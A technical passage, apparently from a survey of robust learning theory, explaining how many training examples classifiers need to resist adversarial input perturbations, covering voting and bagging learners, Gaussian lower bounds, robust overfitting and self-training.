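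This is the average-case error if U(x) contains a single distribution, and the worst-case error if each distribution in U(x) puts all its probability on one point. For a camera that must work in fog, rain or darkness, U(x) might contain three distributions, one for each condition. A classifier would then have to do well in each condition, but not on every possible image of fog.

Suppose each input has at most k perturbation distributions. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that a proper learner can succeed by drawing n perturbations from every distribution for each training example, then minimizing the error on them. In the agnostic setting, n is of order log(1/ε)/ε², and the learner needs about d·log(nk/ε)/ε² training examples. In the realizable setting, the bound is (d·log(nk/ε) + 1/ε)/ε. Both bounds omit the term that depends on δ.

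For three distributions, d = 10 and ε = 0.01, n is about 46,000 and the agnostic bound is about 1.6 million examples, ignoring constants. Doubling the number of distributions adds only about 69,000 examples to the bound. There are far more perturbed images, 138,000 per training example, but a computer can generate them without new labels.

**Smoothed classifiers.** Ahmadi and colleagues also extend the result to infinitely many distributions, provided that each is close to one of k representatives. This covers randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and outputs the most common label. If an attacker moves an image a short distance, the distribution of its noisy copies barely changes, so one representative is enough and the learner can train on noisy copies of unaltered images.

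The two distributions move further apart as r/σ increases, where r is the distance the attacker moves the image and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value. The probability of any event differs between them by at most 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This bound is about 4 percent at r = 0.1σ and 38 percent at r = σ. If the classifier mislabels 1 percent of noisy copies on average, an attack can raise that to at most 5 percent in the first case and 39 percent in the second.

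These figures are for a single noisy copy. For two classes, the majority vote is more robust. At r = σ, an attack can change a correct vote only if the classifier mislabels at least half of the noisy copies after the attack, and so at least 12 percent of them before it. If the classifier mislabels 1 percent of noisy copies on average before the attack, Markov's inequality implies that at most about 9 percent of examples can meet this condition. At r = 0.1σ, the limit is about 2 percent.

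Training on noise thus gives a worst-case guarantee without the factor of p in the tolerant bounds, but the learner has to find a classifier that is accurate under perturbations much larger than the attacker's. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise typically has a length of about 55σ, so at r = σ it moves each image about 55 times as far as the attacker can. If no classifier in the class is accurate under that much noise, the guarantee is of little use.

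Randomized smoothing may give different answers for the same input. Ahmadi and colleagues show how to avoid this by drawing the random numbers in advance and always taking a majority vote over the same draws. To protect against every allowed perturbation, their theorem uses a number of draws proportional to the logarithm of the number of perturbations. With 17^3,072 perturbations and reasonable values for the other parameters, that is about 87 million draws.

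Their experiment used far fewer. They trained 11 CIFAR-10 networks, each with its own fixed set of random filters, and compared their majority vote with an earlier method that draws new filters 30 times for each input. Under a projected gradient descent attack, the fixed filters were slightly more accurate, at 63.0 percent compared with 62.5 percent. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose to 67.0 percent for the fixed filters and 65.9 percent for the earlier method. AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, so it probably wasn't searching effectively against these networks, and their true worst-case accuracy may be well below either figure.

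## How voting removes the general data gap

A majority vote can be right on every perturbation of an input even if each classifier in the vote gets some of them wrong. Suppose 11 classifiers each mislabel 3 of an input's 1,000 perturbations, so each has a worst-case loss of 1. If no more than five classifiers mislabel the same perturbation, the majority is right on all 1,000 and the vote has a worst-case loss of 0. If all 11 mislabel the same three perturbations, the vote does too, and its worst-case loss is still 1.

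Since 2019, researchers have used such votes to learn classes that defeat every proper learner, under the full worst-case standard at the original radius.

### The first voting learner

In 2019, Montasser and colleagues proved that every class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever the perturbation sets. Their learner uses boosting, which combines moderately accurate classifiers into an accurate vote. In the realizable setting, it works as follows:

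1. Run RERM on every group of n training examples, where n is proportional to d. The resulting classifiers are the candidates for the vote.
2. Gather all the perturbations of all the training examples. If exactly the same candidates get two perturbations wrong, keep only one of the two. A finite number remain.
3. Give each remaining perturbation a weight, and find a candidate that is wrong on less than a third of the total weight. Increase the relative weight of the perturbations it gets wrong, and repeat.
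4. Take a majority vote of the chosen candidates. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of them are right on each perturbation.

Step 3 always finds a candidate. By ordinary learning theory, there are at most n perturbations such that any classifier in the class that labels them all correctly is wrong on less than a third of the weight. These perturbations come from at most n training examples, and RERM on those examples produces a classifier that labels all of these perturbations correctly.

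The final vote makes no robust errors on the training data. This alone doesn't guarantee low error on new data, so the argument uses sample compression. If k of the m training examples are enough to reconstruct the vote, the other m − k serve as test data. There are at most m^k ways to choose the k examples, so if k is much smaller than m, a vote with high worst-case error is unlikely to make no robust errors on the test data by chance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case error is at most (k·ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − k).

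Each candidate in the vote depends on n examples, so k is n times the number of candidates. Montasser and colleagues showed that a small number of the chosen candidates can replace the full vote, and that the number needed depends on the dual VC dimension, d*.

The **dual VC dimension**, d*, is the largest number of classifiers for which every combination of labels occurs at some point. It is the VC dimension with the roles of points and classifiers exchanged. Two lines can divide the plane into four regions, one for each combination of labels from two halfspaces. Three lines create at most seven regions, too few for the eight combinations from three halfspaces, so halfspaces in the plane have d* = 2.

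The selected candidates must give the same majority as the full vote at every point. This is a uniform convergence problem in which the classifiers act as the data and the points act as the hypothesis class, so the number of candidates needed is of order d*. For halfspaces and many other natural classes, d* is close to d or at most polynomial in d. For some classes, it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1.

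The bound on the number of examples was therefore of order d·d*/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, d* can be as high as 2,047, which makes the bound about 2 million, compared with 1,000 for ordinary learning. The computation was even less practical, because the learner runs RERM about m^d times. With 1,000 training examples and n = 10, it would have to run RERM on about 2.6 × 10^23 groups.

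Montasser and colleagues asked whether the dependence on d could be linear. They also suggested that robustness researchers consider bagging, a simpler way to build a vote.

### An optimal learner with an unknown rate

*Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) constructs a learner that is nearly optimal for every hypothesis class and every choice of perturbation sets. In the realizable setting, its expected worst-case error on the hardest distribution with 2m − 1 examples is at most four times the lowest error any learner can guarantee with m examples.

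The construction uses a graph in which each node is a data set of m examples on which some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. An edge joins two data sets if they share all but one example, and the two remaining examples have opposite labels but a perturbation in common. A learner that has seen the shared examples and then receives that perturbation can't tell which label is correct.

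Any label the learner chooses will be wrong for one of the two data sets, so choosing a label amounts to pointing the edge towards the data set where that label is correct. The optimal learner directs the edges so that no data set has many examples with edges pointing away from it. If no data set has more than k such examples, the expected worst-case error after m − 1 training examples is at most k/m.

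This learner uses the perturbation sets of all inputs. The 2019 learner and adversarial training use only those of the training examples, and Montasser and colleagues call such learners "local". They give an example in which a local learner fails. The inputs come in pairs with opposite labels, and each pair has a third point that is an allowed perturbation of one of the two. A learner with access to all the perturbation sets can label every third point correctly without any training data. A local learner can do no better than chance on pairs outside its training data, so its average error is at least 1/6.

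The class in that example can label the third points in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite. The example therefore leaves open whether local learners are good enough when d is finite.

The 2022 paper did not determine how k depends on d. The best bound still came from the 2019 vote and had the same factor of d·d*. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that the edges can always be directed so that k is at most of order d. Montasser proved this conjecture in his 2026 preprint by analysing bagging.

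### Choosing the perturbation before the training data

Leo Breiman introduced bagging in 1996 to make unstable learners more accurate. It draws many random samples from the training data, trains a classifier on each, and takes their majority vote. Montasser applies bagging to RERM.

Let h_S be the classifier that RERM produces from a random training set S, and let 1{...} equal 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The expected worst-case error of a single RERM classifier is

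E over (x, y) and S of [ max over z in U(x) of 1{ h_S(z) ≠ y } ].

Here an attacker chooses z after seeing the trained classifier. On the classes with private failure points, this error can stay at 1/4 or more for every m. Taking the maximum before drawing S gives a different quantity:

E over (x, y) of [ max over z in U(x) of Pr over S of { h_S(z) ≠ y } ].

The attacker now knows how RERM behaves on average, but must choose z before the training set is drawn. If RERM were equally likely to produce each of 11 classifiers that make errors on different perturbations of x, the first quantity would be 1 for that x and the second would be 1/11.

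The second quantity is small for every class with a finite VC dimension. Suppose we choose one perturbation φ(x) of every input x in advance and move each input to φ(x). In the realizable setting, RERM is right on every perturbation of its training examples, including φ(x), so it is an ordinary learner with no training errors on the moved inputs. Moving the inputs in a fixed way can't increase the VC dimension, so the average error at the moved inputs is of order d/m, up to a logarithmic factor.

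This holds for every φ that doesn't depend on S, including the one that maps each x to the perturbation RERM is most likely to get wrong. For that φ, the average error is the second quantity above. By Markov's inequality, the share of examples that have a perturbation that at least half of the RERM classifiers get wrong is at most twice this error. On all other examples, the majority vote is right on every perturbation.

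In practice, the learner has only one training set. Montasser's algorithm therefore repeats the following procedure for each classifier in the vote:

1. Choose a length t at random between m/4 and m − 1, and take the first t training examples.
2. Draw t examples from these at random, allowing repeats.
3. Run RERM on the result.

Each example is missing from about 37 percent of such samples. The proof uses it to test the classifiers trained without it, which increases the bound by only a constant factor. Montasser removes the logarithmic factor with a recent result about ordinary learners that make no training errors. The final bound is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

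### Counting held-out failures

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently obtained the same rate using a variant they call binomial bagging. Each classifier in the vote comes from running RERM on a random subset of the training examples, with a coin flip for each example to determine whether it is kept. The full learner takes a majority vote of the classifiers trained on all 2^m possible subsets.

Suppose some classifier in the class makes no robust errors on the m examples. Hold out each example in turn and form the vote from the other m − 1. Let q be the number of held-out examples with at least one perturbation that the vote misclassifies. For each of these examples, pick one such perturbation and call it the example's witness.

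The proof has four steps:

1. For each failed example, at least half of the subsets that omit it lead to classifiers that are wrong at its witness. Since half of all subsets omit the example, this is at least a quarter of all subsets. On average over all subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the witnesses.
2. At least 1/16 of the subsets lead to classifiers that are wrong at q/5 or more witnesses. If the share were smaller, the average would be below (1/16)·q + (15/16)·(q/5), which is q/4.
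3. Let M be the number of different patterns of errors that classifiers in the class can make on the witnesses. Then at least one pattern with q/5 or more errors comes from at least 1/(16M) of all subsets.
4. If a subset keeps an example, RERM's classifier is right on all its perturbations, including the witness. A pattern with r errors can therefore come only from subsets that omit all r of those examples, which are a fraction 2^(−r) of all subsets. Since r is at least q/5, this fraction is at most 2^(−q/5).

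Steps 3 and 4 together give 1/(16M) ≤ 2^(−q/5), or

2^(q/5) ≤ 16M.

The left side grows exponentially with q. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label q points in at most about (eq/d)^d ways (where e is about 2.718), so the right side grows only as a power of q. The inequality therefore fails when q is large, and Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that q is at most 60d.

For d = 1, the number of patterns M is at most 1 + q, and the bound is slightly better:

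| q | 2^(q/5) | 16(1 + q) | Inequality holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 336 | yes |
| 40 | 256 | 656 | yes |
| 48 | 776 | 784 | yes |
| 49 | 891 | 800 | no |
| 60 | 4,096 | 976 | no |

The vote can therefore fail on at most 48 held-out examples, however large m is. Each held-out example comes from the same distribution as a new one, so the expected worst-case error of a vote trained on m − 1 examples is at most 48/m. About 4,800 examples are enough to reduce this error to 1 percent. The bound doesn't depend on the number of perturbations, the radius or the input dimension.

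A bound on the expected error still allows an occasional large error. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri form a separate vote from the first t examples for each t from about m/4 to m − 1, then take a majority vote over the results. If the final vote is wrong on some perturbation, at least half of the separate votes are wrong on it too, so the final vote's worst-case error is at most twice the average worst-case error of the separate votes. This again needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

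This matches the rate for ordinary learning, so no bound that covers all perturbation sets can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Both 2026 papers are preprints, but their proofs of this result differ, and the counting argument is short enough to check by hand.

### When no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic setting, RERM may be wrong even on examples it was trained on, so step 4 no longer works. Hanneke and Shaeiri replace that step with a comparison between kept and omitted examples.

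For each example, call the perturbation that the most classifiers get wrong its worst perturbation, and let p be the share of classifiers trained without the example that get this perturbation wrong. On the examples it keeps, RERM makes no more robust errors than the classifier that is best on the full data. The kept examples are chosen by coin flips, so errors at fixed perturbations can't be much more common among the omitted ones. So the average of p over all the examples is at most the lowest worst-case training error in the class plus a term of order √(d/m).

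A majority vote could still have up to twice this error, because it fails whenever p reaches one half. Suppose half the examples have label 0 and p = 0.6, and the other half have label 1 and p = 0. The average of p is 0.3, but the majority vote fails on half the examples. The learner could avoid these failures by giving label 1 only when more than 70 percent of the classifiers vote for it.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner therefore chooses the threshold from the data. It forms the votes from the first two thirds of the training examples and picks the threshold that makes the fewest worst-case errors on the last third. At least one threshold always has an error no higher than the average of p. This is because an example with a given p is misclassified at a share p of the thresholds between 0 and 1, so the error averaged over all thresholds equals the average of p.

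A more careful version of the argument gives the optimal bound for each value of L, the lowest worst-case error in the class. Leaving out the terms that depend on δ, the excess error ε is of order √(L·d/m) + d/m, as in ordinary learning. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the learner needs about 2,600 examples if L is 1 percent and 32,000 if L is 30 percent. The single bound that holds for every L is of order d/ε², or 100,000 examples.

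Only Hanneke and Shaeiri's longer proof establishes this optimal agnostic rate. Montasser also proves an agnostic bound, using the 2019 method of finding the largest part of the training data that one classifier can fit robustly and boosting on that part. His bound has an extra factor of log²(m) inside the square root, but it still confirms that the dependence on d is linear.

### Earlier claims about unlimited data

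Proper learners need arbitrarily many examples to robustly learn some classes of VC dimension 1, but the 2026 results show that other learners can avoid this.

For small colour images, we saw a class of VC dimension 1 for which no proper learner can reliably get its worst-case error below 1/8 with 4,500 examples. For the same class, a binomial-bagging vote trained on about 2,700 examples has an expected worst-case error of at most 1/56. By Markov's inequality, its error exceeds 1/8 with probability at most 1/7. The same 2,700 examples are enough even if there are infinitely many perturbations.

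The same applies to the repaired version of Robey and colleagues' construction. With 30,000 centres, a proper learner needs more than 10,000 examples under the worst-case standard and none at the chosen tolerance. A voting learner needs at most about 2,700 examples under the worst-case standard, however many centres there are. The tolerance can still save data, but for a class of fixed VC dimension and a fixed target error, the saving is bounded.

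The new bounds compare the hardest cases for robust learning and for ordinary learning, so the two may still need different amounts of data on a particular distribution.

In 2022, Montasser and colleagues gave a more natural example where robust learning needs less data than ordinary learning. The task is to learn a halfspace over inputs with infinitely many features, when an attacker may change all but k of them at will. The VC dimension is infinite, so ordinary learning is impossible. But a robust halfspace can rely only on the k protected features, so a number of examples proportional to k is enough in the realizable setting.

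No bound in terms of d alone can account for such cases. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that the right measure for a particular class and choice of perturbation sets is the largest m for which some finite part of their graph has an edge for every example in every data set. Hanneke and Shaeiri list this conjecture as an open problem.

### When a single classifier is enough

Sometimes the learner can replace the vote with a single classifier from the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri give a condition for this based on the projection number, which is the smallest k, starting from 2, with the following property. For any finite collection of classifiers from the class, some classifier in the class agrees with the collection's majority vote at every point where fewer than a fraction 1/k of the collection disagree with that vote.

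Thresholds on a line have a projection number of 2, because a majority vote of thresholds is itself a threshold. If the projection number k is finite, a proper learner can replace the vote with a single hypothesis from the class, and it needs on the order of (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting.

The classes with private failure points have no finite projection number. At each point near a block's centres, almost all of the block's classifiers vote for label 1, but the construction removed every classifier that gives label 1 to all these points.

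### Votes under the probabilistic standard

The 2026 theorems concern the worst-case loss, but they also bound the probabilistic error, since it can't exceed the worst-case error. At any ρ, the vote's probabilistic error is at most ε above the lowest worst-case error in the class. This guarantee takes on the order of d/ε² examples, without the factor of ln(d/ρ) in the corresponding bound for RERM.

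An engineer who chooses a positive ρ would rather match the best classifier at that ρ, whose error may be much lower. The proofs don't extend to this goal because they depend on RERM being right on every perturbation of a kept example. A classifier that meets only the probabilistic standard on that example can still mislabel any particular perturbation, including the witness.

A majority vote can do worse than every classifier in it. Suppose three classifiers each mislabel 10 of an input's 1,000 perturbations, so each meets the standard at ρ = 0.01. If each pair shares five errors and no perturbation fools all three, then two of the three classifiers are wrong on 15 perturbations. The majority vote mislabels all 15 and violates the standard. This can't happen under the worst-case standard, because if every classifier is right on every perturbation, so is their majority vote.

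The 2026 results therefore don't show that the probabilistic standard needs more data than the worst-case one. The theorem that proper learners can fail at every ρ below 1 leaves open whether a voting learner could do better, and the worst-case proofs don't provide such a learner.

### The cost in computation

The full binomial-bagging vote requires 2^m runs of RERM, but a random selection of the subsets is enough, for the same reason that the 2019 learner could use a selection of its candidates. Montasser's algorithm runs RERM on the order of d* + log(1/δ) times in total. Hanneke and Shaeiri's version needs a similar number of runs for each of its separate votes, and the number of votes grows with m. In both cases the runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel. Boosting rounds must run in sequence, because each round depends on the errors of the previous ones.

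The number of runs can still be exponential in d, because d* can be. This problem does not arise in ordinary learning, where Larsen proved in 2023 that bagging reaches the optimal rate with a number of ERM runs that grows only as log m. Later work reduced this number to three.

Montasser proves that robust learning can't always achieve a similar reduction. His theorem applies to learners that know the class only through the classifiers RERM returns, though they may evaluate those classifiers at any point and combine them in any way. For every d and m, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any such learner can fail if it runs RERM fewer than d* times. On some realizable problem, its worst-case error exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

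The simplest case has d = 1 and d* = 3, so the learner may run RERM only twice. In this class, all classifiers except at most one agree at any given point. Whichever two classifiers f₁ and f₂ RERM returns, there are two points u and v with these labels:

| Classifier | Label of u | Label of v |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 1 | 1 |
| All others | 1 | 0 |

Neither f₁ nor f₂ distinguishes u from v. The classifier with zero worst-case error is almost certainly among the others, so the correct labels of u and v are opposite. An attacker can move some inputs with label 1 to u and some with label 0 to v. The class contains many copies of this arrangement with the points shuffled independently, so the learner can't tell from the training examples which point is which in a new copy. It can only guess, so its expected error is close to one half.

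A majority vote of any three different classifiers in this class is right on all the allowed perturbations, because at most one classifier disagrees with the rest at any point. For d = 10, the same construction allows up to 1,023 classifiers to disagree with the rest at a point, so a learner may need 2,047 runs.

These classes are highly artificial. The class for d = 1 and ten training examples contains about 10^38 classifiers. For networks with threshold activations, d* is at most polynomial in d. A learner with more information about the class than RERM provides might also need fewer runs.

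Even a single run of RERM may take too long. ERM is a special case of RERM, and finding the halfspace with the fewest training errors is already NP-hard when no halfspace fits the data perfectly. In general, RERM also has to check every perturbation of every training example. But Montasser's theorem implies that if RERM is efficient for some class and perturbation sets, and d* isn't too large, then robust learning in the realizable setting is efficient.

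For neural networks, learners have to use adversarial training instead, and the guarantees no longer apply. The counting proof requires that there be no failures around any kept example, but an adversarially trained network may have undetected failures around its own training images. If many networks trained on different subsets share these failures, voting won't correct them.

Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether votes of adversarially trained networks do better on new data. One reason is robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training keeps lowering the robust loss on the training images but makes the network less robust on new ones. They also speculate that very large networks may already gain some of the benefit of voting, since theorists have found close connections between ensembles and single wider models in simplified settings. Hanneke and Shaeiri don't claim a formal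 equivalence for robust learning.

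## Why robustness can still need more data on particular problems

Ordinary and robust learning have matching rates on their hardest distributions. On an easier distribution, ordinary learning may need very few examples while robust learning still needs many. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known case, in which no learner can close the gap, including one that predicts by a vote of several classifiers.

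### One example for accuracy, several for robustness

In their Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + noise.

Here θ is a vector of p numbers that the learner doesn't know. Its Euclidean length is √p, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. The noise in each coordinate is normal with standard deviation σ.

A simple learner takes one training example (x, y) and outputs the linear classifier with weights w = yx and threshold 0.

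Suppose p = 3,072, σ = 4 and every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1. A single coordinate predicts the label poorly, because the noise is four times as large as the signal. But over all the coordinates the signal adds up to about 3,072, while the noise mostly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of about 914. The learner's standard error is therefore only about 0.05 percent after one example.

If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to r = 1/2, a robust classifier still exists, since using θ as the weights gives a worst-case error of about 2 in a trillion. But the learned weights are mostly noise, with an average size of 3.3. An attacker who pushes every coordinate in the harmful direction can shift the total by about 5,050, well over the signal of 3,072, so the worst-case error of the learned classifier is about 98 percent.

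Averaging yx over m training examples divides the noise in each weight by √m. Here, eight examples bring the worst-case error below 1 percent.

By the same reasoning, the gap grows with p. As long as noise dominates the weights, the attacker can shift the total by about 0.8rσp/√m. The signal is about p, so m has to exceed roughly 0.64r²σ². One example is enough for standard accuracy if σ² is at most a small multiple of √p. With σ² at that limit, the number of examples needed for robustness grows as r²√p. If p is 100 times larger and σ² is 10 times larger, one example still gives a standard error below 0.1 percent, but robustness takes about 40 examples instead of eight. Increasing both by the same factors again raises the number to about 340.

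Random perturbations have little effect here, because a uniform draw from the attacker's range shifts the total with a standard deviation of only 66. With one training example, the probabilistic error at ρ = 0.01 is about 0.1 percent, so the relaxed standard needs essentially no more data than ordinary accuracy.

### A lower bound for every learner

A better method than averaging might need fewer examples. To rule out a large improvement, Schmidt and colleagues draw the coordinates of θ from a standard normal distribution and analyze what a learner could infer about them from the training data.

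Let t be the best estimate of θ from the training data. Given only those data, new inputs with label +1 are normally distributed around t, and those with label −1 are normally distributed around −t with the same spread. If every coordinate of t is between −r and r, an attacker can subtract t from every input labelled +1 and add t to every input labelled −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.

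When m is much smaller than σ², a typical coordinate of t is about √m/σ in size, and the largest of the p coordinates is about √(2 ln p) times that. The attack therefore works until m reaches the order of r²σ²/ln p. Averaging is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible learner.

This attacker needs the training data but not the classifier, and uses only one perturbation for each class. The lower bound therefore also applies without an attacker if the class means can shift by up to r per coordinate between training and deployment.

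The bound is weak for inputs of realistic size. With 3,072 coordinates and σ = 4, it doesn't rule out a learner that succeeds with one example. With 31 million coordinates and σ = 40, it shows that any learner with 11 examples has an average worst-case error of at least 47 percent, but 11 is far fewer than the 340 examples that averaging requires.

### Why the general bound still holds

The learner in this model outputs a halfspace, and halfspaces in p dimensions have a VC dimension of p + 1. At ε = 0.01 and p = 3,072, the general rate of d/ε is about 307,000 examples for both ordinary and robust learning, ignoring constants. In the Gaussian example, ordinary learning needs one and robust learning needs eight. Since √p grows more slowly than p, the gap between the two can widen indefinitely without contradicting the general bound.

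Ordinary learning is much easier in the Gaussian model than on the distribution behind the d/ε lower bound, where the label of one rare point reveals nothing about the labels of the others. In the Gaussian model, every example contains a little information about every coordinate of θ. Standard accuracy requires the weights to be right only on average, because their errors cancel out. An attacker can make those errors add up, so robustness requires the individual weights to be more accurate.

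Voting works on the classes with private failure points because the training data already contain enough information for a robust prediction. It can't supply the information about θ that is missing from the data.

### When rounding removes the gap

Schmidt and colleagues also study a Bernoulli model, in which every coordinate of x is +1 or −1. Each class has a pattern of p such values, and the two patterns are opposites. Each coordinate of an input independently matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ.

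One example is again enough to reach a standard error of 1 percent if τ is at least a constant times p^(−1/4). For p = 3,072, a matching probability of 0.67 is enough.

Learning a robust linear classifier takes far more data. When r is below 3τ, it takes at least on the order of r²p/ln p examples. Since τ is of order p^(−1/4), this lower bound is again about √p, up to a logarithmic factor, when r is close to 3τ. When r is above 3τ, every linear classifier has a worst-case error of at least 1/6, however much data it is trained on.

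But the learner can round each coordinate to +1 or −1 before applying the linear classifier. This removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. The gap of order √p comes from restricting the learner to linear classifiers.

Handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, so thresholding should work on them too. Adding a layer that thresholds the pixels greatly reduced the number of images that robust training needed. Even with ordinary training, networks with this layer were nearly as robust as the best networks of the time to pixel changes of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10's colour photographs.

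The Gaussian lower bound may also not apply to real images. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the noise in real images may be smaller, or that a learner may have prior knowledge of the classes. The bound applies to learners that must work for most values of θ, and a network's architecture can favour the values that occur in practice.

### When a perturbation changes the correct label

Up to this point, the correct label of a perturbed input has been the label of the original. But a few strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, instead assume that a target function c gives the correct label of every possible input, and define the worst-case error as

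Pr[ h(z) ≠ c(z) for at least one z in U(x) ].

They call this the "exact-in-the-ball" error, and the usual error "constant-in-the-ball". The target always has zero exact-in-the-ball error, but the training data may not be enough to identify the target.

Suppose the inputs are strings of bits and an attacker may flip one bit. The target is either the first bit or the second. In the population these two bits always agree, and 00 and 11 are equally common. Ordinary learning is trivial because both functions label every unaltered input correctly. But if the attacker flips the first bit, the two functions disagree, and the training data don't show which is right. Any learner therefore has an average error of at least 1/2 on at least one of the two targets, however much data it has.

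Under the usual definition, no classifier can have a worst-case error below 1/2 on this problem. An input starting with 11 and one starting with 00 have opposite labels, but an attacker can turn either into the same string starting with 01. A constant classifier achieves an error of 1/2 without any data. The error is 1/2 under both definitions, but it counts as a failure to learn only under the exact-in-the-ball definition.

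Gourdeau and colleagues extend the argument to almost every class of functions. Against an attacker who can flip one bit, a class is learnable on every distribution from a number of examples polynomial in p only if it contains at most two functions and they differ on every input.

Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, contrasts this with the 2019 guarantee of Montasser and colleagues, which uses the usual definition. If c gives the same label to every point in U(x) for every x in the population, the two definitions agree and the bounds for voting learners apply. The impossibility result therefore depends on populations in which an attacker can change the true label of some inputs.

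Exact-in-the-ball learning can require many examples even under a uniform distribution. A monotone conjunction outputs 1 if all the bits in a chosen set are 1. Take two conjunctions of 20 bits each, with no bits in common, and an attacker who may flip r = 10 bits. Each conjunction outputs 1 on only about one random string in a million. With 360,000 training examples, there is an even chance that both conjunctions would label every example 0, so the learner could not tell them apart. Yet on about half of all strings, the attacker can make one conjunction output 1 while the other still outputs 0. The learner's expected error is therefore at least about 1/8 for one of the two targets.

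Robust learning generally needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with r. Ordinary learning of conjunctions needs a number proportional to p. If r is at most of order log p, a polynomial number of examples is also enough for robust learning on any distribution where flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor.

Letting the learner ask for the labels of points near its training examples doesn't remove the exponential growth. The thesis shows that some classes become learnable on every distribution when the learner has an oracle that checks whether the classifier agrees with the target throughout U(x), and returns a counterexample if it doesn't.

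### Overfitting in adversarial training

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On all three, reaching a given accuracy under attack took considerably more images than reaching the same accuracy without an attack. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

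On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly, even under attack. It labelled about 87 percent of unaltered test images correctly, but only 47 percent of test images under attack. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was around 90 percent on test images and not much higher on training images.

These experiments show how much data adversarial training needs, which may be more than the best learner needs. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that training for too long widens the gap. The table gives their robust test errors under a projected gradient descent attack, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

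| Images | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest error came shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Stopping at that point made plain adversarial training as good as TRADES, a newer method with a reported error of 43.4 percent. The lowest errors slightly understate the true error, because the researchers used the test images to choose when to stop.

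Larger networks did not prevent this robust overfitting. Penalties on large weights and several ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images was the only method that sometimes did better, but its results varied widely from one point in training to another.

Training on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images can thus produce a robust error of 43 or 51 percent, depending on when training stops. This kind of overfitting probably caused some of the gap that Schmidt and colleagues measured, but it can't explain the whole gap, because the error is still 43 percent with early stopping.

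Later researchers have tried to reduce robust overfitting by smoothing what the network learns, or by changing how it trains on the adversarial examples that cause most of the overfitting. The preprint *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and tries to connect robust generalization with the "law of robustness". Under this law, a network needs many more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit them at all.

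Their result concerns functions that predict a number, with squared error as the loss. Let v be the variance of the noise in the labels, e the average squared error on the unaltered training data, and L the most that the function's output can change per unit of distance. If √e + Lr is below √v, the worst-case squared error is higher on new data than on the training data by at least

v − (√e + Lr)².

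With v = 0.25, e = 0.01 and Lr = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.21. But the bound is 0.24 at r = 0, so it reflects ordinary overfitting to noisy labels and doesn't show that robustness requires more data.

More and colleagues also derive a lower bound on L that grows as m^(1/p). For m = 50,000 images with p = 3,072 colour values each, m^(1/p) is about 1.004, so adding more images of this size would barely change the bound.

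### Replacing labels with unlabelled data

In the Gaussian example, a learner with one labelled input can label new inputs almost perfectly. It can therefore label seven more inputs itself and average all eight, which is enough for robustness, without being given any more labels.

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) prove that this procedure, called self-training, works more generally in the Gaussian model. They set the noise so that m₀ labelled examples give a standard error of at most 1/3. When robust learning would need many more labelled examples than m₀, the same m₀ labels and on the order of r²√(p·m₀) unlabelled inputs reduce the expected worst-case error to 0.1 percent. Some of the learner's own labels are wrong, but the average still points towards θ, and the noise in that average shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

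Irrelevant inputs make self-training less efficient. If half the unlabelled inputs are pure noise and belong to neither class, the learner needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many unlabelled inputs in total.

For neural networks, Carmon and colleagues train one network in the ordinary way, use it to label extra images, and then train a second network for robustness on all the images. With 500,000 extra images from the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from, the second network was 62.5 percent accurate under their strongest attack, compared with 55.4 percent for TRADES without the extra images. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 84.9 to 89.7 percent. A second network trained in the ordinary way on the same images had zero accuracy under attack.

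SVHN allows a more direct test of whether labels matter, because its 531,000 extra images come with labels that researchers can hide. Adding these images without their labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points over training on the 73,000 main images alone. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

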